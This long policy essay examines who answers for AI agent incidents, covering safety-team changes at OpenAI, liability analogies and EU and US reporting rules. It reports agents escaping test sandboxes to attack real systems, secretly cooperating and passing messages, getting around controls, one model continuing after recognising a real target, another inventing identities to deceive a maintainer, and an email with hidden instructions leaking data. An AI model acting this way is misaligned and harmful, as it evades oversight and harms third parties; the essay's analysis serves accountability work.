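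This is a reasonable aim. Safety staff who work alongside researchers may hear about a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas the regulator's specialists who might have questioned the 737 MAX's flight software never received the documents describing its new role. But Glaese answers for both research progress and safety, so when the two conflict, she can settle the matter before anyone outside her department knows about it.

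The change made the safety function less independent of line management without joining it to the security function. It came after 27 June, so it can't have influenced the advice given that day, but it could affect how freely safety staff object next time.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded, at the end of July, the preparedness team that assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports both accounts and notes that the Financial Times has not withdrawn its own.

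Senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, including biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI says that these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In the original article, Constantin objected that no single team had an overview of all these subjects any longer. OpenAI could reply that Jain has that overview.

For an incident like the one in June, which leader would be called matters more. The subjects the spokesperson listed were cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI. A case of agents secretly cooperating during a hacking test could go to the cybersecurity leader because of the test, or to an alignment specialist because of the cooperation.

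In October the company dismissed three safety employees. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the outside organisations that studied the agents. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) sets out what each side has said.

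OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, and that it found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its policies. It has not published the details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

The three deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press and any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. Korbak says the company told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

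Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Even a justified dismissal for breaking a company's rules on information can frighten colleagues who don't know the grounds for it. In a joint letter, the three said current employees were afraid to speak up. They have an interest in making that claim, but anyone who might have to stop an important experiment will notice what happens to colleagues who did related work. OpenAI could reduce the fear without disclosing personal details by promising in writing never to punish anyone for stopping an experiment in good faith.

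The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict outside reviewers. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists METR among four organisations that OpenAI has since chosen to assess its work from inside the company. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of this kind.

The fear about restrictions has more support. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI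 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An assessor with this access could study how a monitor performed but might never see what responders wrote to one another on a day like 27 June.

### Stop, isolate, notify, restart

An incident involving an agent calls for at least four decisions, and the same person need not make them all. The division suggested below is based on the incidents described so far, and no developer has tested it.

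| Decision | Owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The person on call that hour, from either safety or security; the experiment's manager can also do it | Waiting for agreement costs more than an unnecessary stop |
| Isolate systems | The security chief, or a named deputy on duty | Closing a shared service interrupts other teams, and security staff know what depends on it |
| Notify those affected | The head of compliance | Legal deadlines may start before anyone knows the cause |
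| Restart | The leader of the incident command, with written agreement from the heads of safety and security | The people who need the results shouldn't decide alone that the danger is over |

During an overnight incident, a job title is useful only if the rota lists a name and telephone number for it. O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to decide in advance who takes over when a senior decision-maker is unavailable.

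Notifying a victim is different from telling the public. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will investigate and disclose such cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also introducing a process for raising safety issues internally. Those steps help researchers and staff, but a company with an intruder in its systems needs a call the same day, even if the developer can't yet explain what its agent was doing.

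The decision to restart may have mattered most in July, because the tests OpenAI resumed on 7 July led to the breach. Stopping the run on 27 June would have achieved little if the company had restarted it two days later with the same agents and a similar way out.

OpenAI was more careful after the September escape. According to The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of this type. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case like the one a manufacturer prepares for an infusion pump. Raj reports that every research job involving agents now needs an approved safety case, though the value of that approval depends on whether the approver can refuse.

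Drug trials offer a model for separating the decision to pause from the decision to resume. O'Brien and colleagues describe how either the company or an independent safety board can pause a vaccine trial when a participant falls ill. Resuming takes the agreement of people who don't profit from the vaccine. The board investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its recommendation.

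At OpenAI, the head of safety belongs to a department that also has to deliver research, so their signature would carry more weight if a refusal to sign went straight to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If OpenAI had required that signature on 7 July, a safety specialist might have asked whether the agents still had tasks they couldn't solve and whether they could still leave one another messages.

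## Who answers when developer, tester and customer each hold a part

Someone who refuses to sign can stop a developer from restarting its own tests, but other companies may control part of the system that fails. Irregular built the environments from which Anthropic's models reached the internet. Once a model is on sale, customers connect it to mailboxes and files that its developer never sees.

The table divides responsibility in two cases: the test environment that Anthropic and Irregular left connected to the internet, and the email with hidden instructions for a sales manager's AI assistant. The second case assumes that one company trained the assistant's model, another built the assistant, and the manager's employer bought it.

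| | Open connection in a test | Hidden instructions in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trained the model and told it that it had no internet access | Trained a model that follows strangers' instructions |
| Tester or product maker | Built the environment and chose the fictional target | Built the assistant and its filters |
| Customer | Not involved | Decided which files the assistant could open and where it could send data |
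| Third party harmed | Owned the real systems that the model attacked | Had their names and addresses leaked |

In both cases, more than one organisation could have prevented the harm. Anthropic says live monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

The third party had the least information and the least ability to act. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and reviewed it only when prompted by something unrelated. Nuclear power, aviation and healthcare have each had to decide who answers when several organisations contribute to a hazard.

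### Nuclear operators

Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the organisation licensed to run a nuclear plant has prime responsibility for its safety and cannot delegate that responsibility. A contractor maintained the intrusion detectors at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, but when the detectors stayed broken, the regulator barred TEPCO from restarting the plant.

Many countries also *channel* liability for nuclear accidents to the operator. People harmed by an accident claim compensation from the operator alone and don't have to prove negligence. The operator has to carry insurance or other financial cover, and many laws limit how much it must pay. After the Fukushima accident, claimants sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors. A Tokyo court rejected the claim in 2016 because Japanese law makes the operator alone liable.

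This helps victims a great deal, because they don't need to find out which supplier made the mistake. But a supplier who will never pay for an accident has less reason to improve its design. One company may also be unable to pay for everything. Japanese law sets no limit on an operator's liability, but TEPCO needed government support to compensate victims.

Channelling liability to Anthropic would suit the test. Anthropic chose to run it, knew the model best and wanted the results, so it resembles a plant operator. A company that Claude attacked could claim from Anthropic without having to find out who had left the connection open, and Anthropic could recover some of the money from Irregular if their contract allowed it.

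It fits the email case less well, because nobody there clearly corresponds to the operator. The sales manager's employer would have little reason to limit what the assistant could open if the developer always paid. But if the employer always paid, a small company could be liable for a fault in a model it can't inspect or repair.

### Airlines and their contractors

Under American and European rules, an airline that hires another company to maintain its aircraft remains responsible for their condition. The contractor can still be penalised or sued, unlike a supplier under nuclear channelling.

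In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold brought down ValuJet flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet's maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had packed chemical oxygen generators without safety caps and labelled them as empty. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed SabreTech for this, ValuJet for failing to oversee its contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in such cargo holds.

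This rule gives an airline a reason to inspect its contractors' work, but the inspections need staff who can recognise bad work. An airline that hires contractors to save money may have cut those staff.

This arrangement fits the test best of the three. Anthropic would answer for the test even though Irregular built the environment, and it could easily have checked the connection itself. Irregular would still answer for its own mistakes.

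Part of the email case already works this way. Under European data protection law, a company that decides how to use personal data normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator after learning of a leak, even if a supplier's product caused it. So the sales manager's employer would answer for the assistant. But few customers could judge how a developer trained its model, whereas an airline can send an inspector to a workshop.

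### Device makers and hospitals

Healthcare divides responsibility according to what each party controls. The infusion pump's manufacturer repairs its software, and the hospital protects the network and installs the updates. If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, American rules require the hospital to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. The hospital must also tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to report to the FDA.

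This arrangement gives each task to someone who can do it, and passes information from the wards to the engineers who can change the design. However, a hazard such as a wrong dose limit may still be handled by neither side.

Shared responsibility fits the email case best, because no single party controls enough to prevent every such attack. The developer can train the model to resist hidden instructions, the product maker can filter them out, and the employer can stop the assistant from sending data to unknown addresses. The employer would also have to tell the other two about an attack, as a hospital does after a death.

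A contract can require this. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements oblige suppliers to report incidents that begin in the supplier's environment and spread to the company's own. But someone whose address leaked through the assistant may have no contract with any of the companies involved, and the strangers whose systems Claude attacked had none.

### Anthropic's answer

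Anthropic wrote on 30 July 2026 that many factors had contributed to the three incidents, but that it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". It attributed this approach to a *blameless postmortem* culture, in which staff look for the causes of a failure without punishing the people involved.

This is close to the airline's position but narrower, because Anthropic took responsibility for the repairs and the statement doesn't mention compensation. Anthropic's approach lets repairs begin before the two companies agree on what went wrong, but it draws attention away from Irregular, whose environments other developers also use. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and those developers need its findings more than they need the repairs.

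A month later, Anthropic set out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The table compares the main practices with what happened in the tests.

| Practice | Why it might have helped |
|---|---|
| Run tests in a hardened sandbox, without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation | A check would have exposed the open connection |
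| Confirm that the task can be solved | In two of the three incidents, the model turned to real systems after failing to reach its fictional target |
| Give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access") | The prompt made a false claim, which helped the models treat real systems as part of the exercise |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes beyond its scope | Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in four runs after recognising that its target was real |

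Anthropic also wants testers to have the model try to break out of the sandbox before the evaluation begins. They should do this under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably stop a model that goes beyond its scope.

Anthropic says it follows the practices itself and that outside tests have resumed with them in place. It had already promised more rigorous checks on its suppliers, but it doesn't say who will inspect a tester's sandbox or how often. Inspection matters because a contractor can have procedures and not follow them, as ValuJet's contractor did when it packed oxygen generators.

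The practices also put outside testers in an awkward position because, unlike mechanics who work for an airline, they are supposed to judge the developer's model independently. Containment rules shouldn't affect that judgement, as long as the developer doesn't use them as a reason to exclude a tester who criticizes the model.

These practices don't apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards, so they don't cover the email case. Anthropic is preparing separate practices for partners who use Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards.

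### What developers must report

The laws on the most capable models place reporting duties mainly on developers. They differ most over what counts as an incident.

| | Who reports, and when | What counts | Does an intrusion by the developer's own model count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, "without undue delay" | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | If the harm is serious enough, though lawyers disagree about tests before release |
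| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, within 2 to 15 days | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Yes, if serious, within five days, but with the same disagreement about tests |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Usually not, if nobody is hurt |
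| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, within 72 hours | Largely the same as in California | Usually not, if nobody is hurt |
| White House accord | Nobody has a legal duty | No legal definition | No legal duty |

### The European rules

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a developer whose model poses what the Act calls *systemic risk* to report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The developer answers to the European Commission's AI Office for both duties. The cybersecurity duty mainly protects the model from theft and intrusion, so the reporting duty matters more when the model itself breaks into a system.

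The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, doesn't mention cyberattacks, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The five days start when developers learn that their model was involved, so a developer that is slow to recognise its own agents gets a later deadline. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so its five days would have ended on 25 July, 12 days after the attack.

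The developer's first report can leave out the root causes, but its final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, has to analyse them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses a draft of the code, objected that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis. The final code does call for the inputs the model received and any failure of the developer's measures against systemic risk. Those measures include how the developer allocates responsibility, so a thorough report on the Hugging Face breach would have to cover the on-call staff's decisions as well as the model's actions.

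Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so many experts think it didn't apply to these incidents. But Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) also considers that breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

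The Commission's reading makes sense for victims, who suffer the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But it makes the duty to report depend on how the test turns out, so a developer that finds its agents trying to escape the sandbox would not have to report it until they succeeded.

A second difficulty is deciding how harm affects the duty to report. OpenAI's agents spent two months exchanging about 18,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so it isn't clear which deadline applied. The Commission confirmed that it had received a report but wouldn't say when. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report in another case, known as "RubyGems", and that the law is unclear about how serious an incident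 must be to require one.

Outside researchers found the agents on the wiki, and a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

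The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early November the Commission had asked for information but had not announced any penalty.

### Responsibility inside the company, according to the code

The code also asks developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk. A board committee or similar body oversees the work. Executives in charge of research or products own the risks and manage the response to serious incidents. Another executive supports and monitors them, and an auditor or equivalent checks whether it all works. Developers can choose a different structure if they can justify it.

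Under the code, the executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. OpenAI, which signed the code, put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety in July. She could not fill the monitoring role under that rule, so OpenAI would have to name someone else or justify another arrangement.

Research or product executives in charge of incident response have the same conflict of interest as the manager of an experiment. The code doesn't specify whether the monitoring executive can overrule them, or who may stop a run at night.

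### The American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the model is on sale, so it avoids the European argument about tests. But its definition of an incident is much narrower, and includes stolen or altered weights, or loss of control of a model, only if somebody dies or is injured. The definition also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

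A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, but lawyers could disagree about whether they used deception. The models in Irregular's environments left through an open connection, so they had no need to deceive Anthropic. Mythos 5 invented identities during the British government's test, but it used them to deceive a software maintainer, not its developer.

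A model could therefore break into several companies without its developer having to report it to California's emergency office. The high threshold keeps minor faults from overwhelming the office, but it also means the office may not learn of an intrusion until it has hurt somebody.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours but largely follows California's definitions, so it has the same gap. Neither law makes a testing firm or an ordinary customer report an incident involving somebody else's model.

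On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on AI at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies that follow it might prevent more incidents, but the accord is voluntary, so a victim can't use it to demand an explanation.

OpenAI has asked Congress for stricter rules, including a duty to give written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. That duty would cover the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to prove injury or deception. But Anthropic's models went through an open connection, so a developer could argue that they hadn't circumvented anything. A rule about unauthorised access to other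 people's systems would cover both cases.

In July, members of the House of Representatives also proposed mandatory security audits for developers of the most powerful models (Reuters, 2026). The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors.

Research on incident reporting can separate safety from security, as the companies it studies do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) drew lessons for the United States from nine safety-critical industries. It covered safety incidents but excluded incidents in which an outsider compromises a model, though it acknowledged that the two can be related. A reporting system with that scope might accept a report that an assistant leaked addresses by mistake but reject one in which an attacker's email caused the same leak.

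### Who investigates

A report gives a regulator the developer's account, but somebody still has to check it. On 28 July, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate serious incidents involving misaligned models. METR wants them to lead the investigations, or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

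The investigators would first find out what happened, including which safeguards were running, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived people or worked with other agents. Then they would look for the cause in the model's training and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would remove that cause.

To do this, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

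METR's own visit to OpenAI was much more limited. In a letter citing the New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complains that OpenAI dictated the terms. METR has an interest in its proposal, since it would be an obvious choice to carry out such investigations. But the limits of the visit support its argument that investigators need more access.

METR's questions mostly concern the model. The answers would help explain why agents attacked Hugging Face, but not necessarily why on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. Investigators could ask about that in interviews, if their remit allowed it. After the crash of a 737 MAX, investigators asked about the managers as well as the software.

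Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, say that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the breach. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside specialists such as METR. The National Transportation Safety Board is a useful precedent because it doesn't regulate the airlines it investigates. American law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information.

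Such a body would need powers over testers and customers as well as developers. The AI Office can send binding requests to the providers of general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office could use that power to request Anthropic's records of the misunderstanding about internet access, but probably not Irregular's, because Irregular tests models and doesn't provide them.
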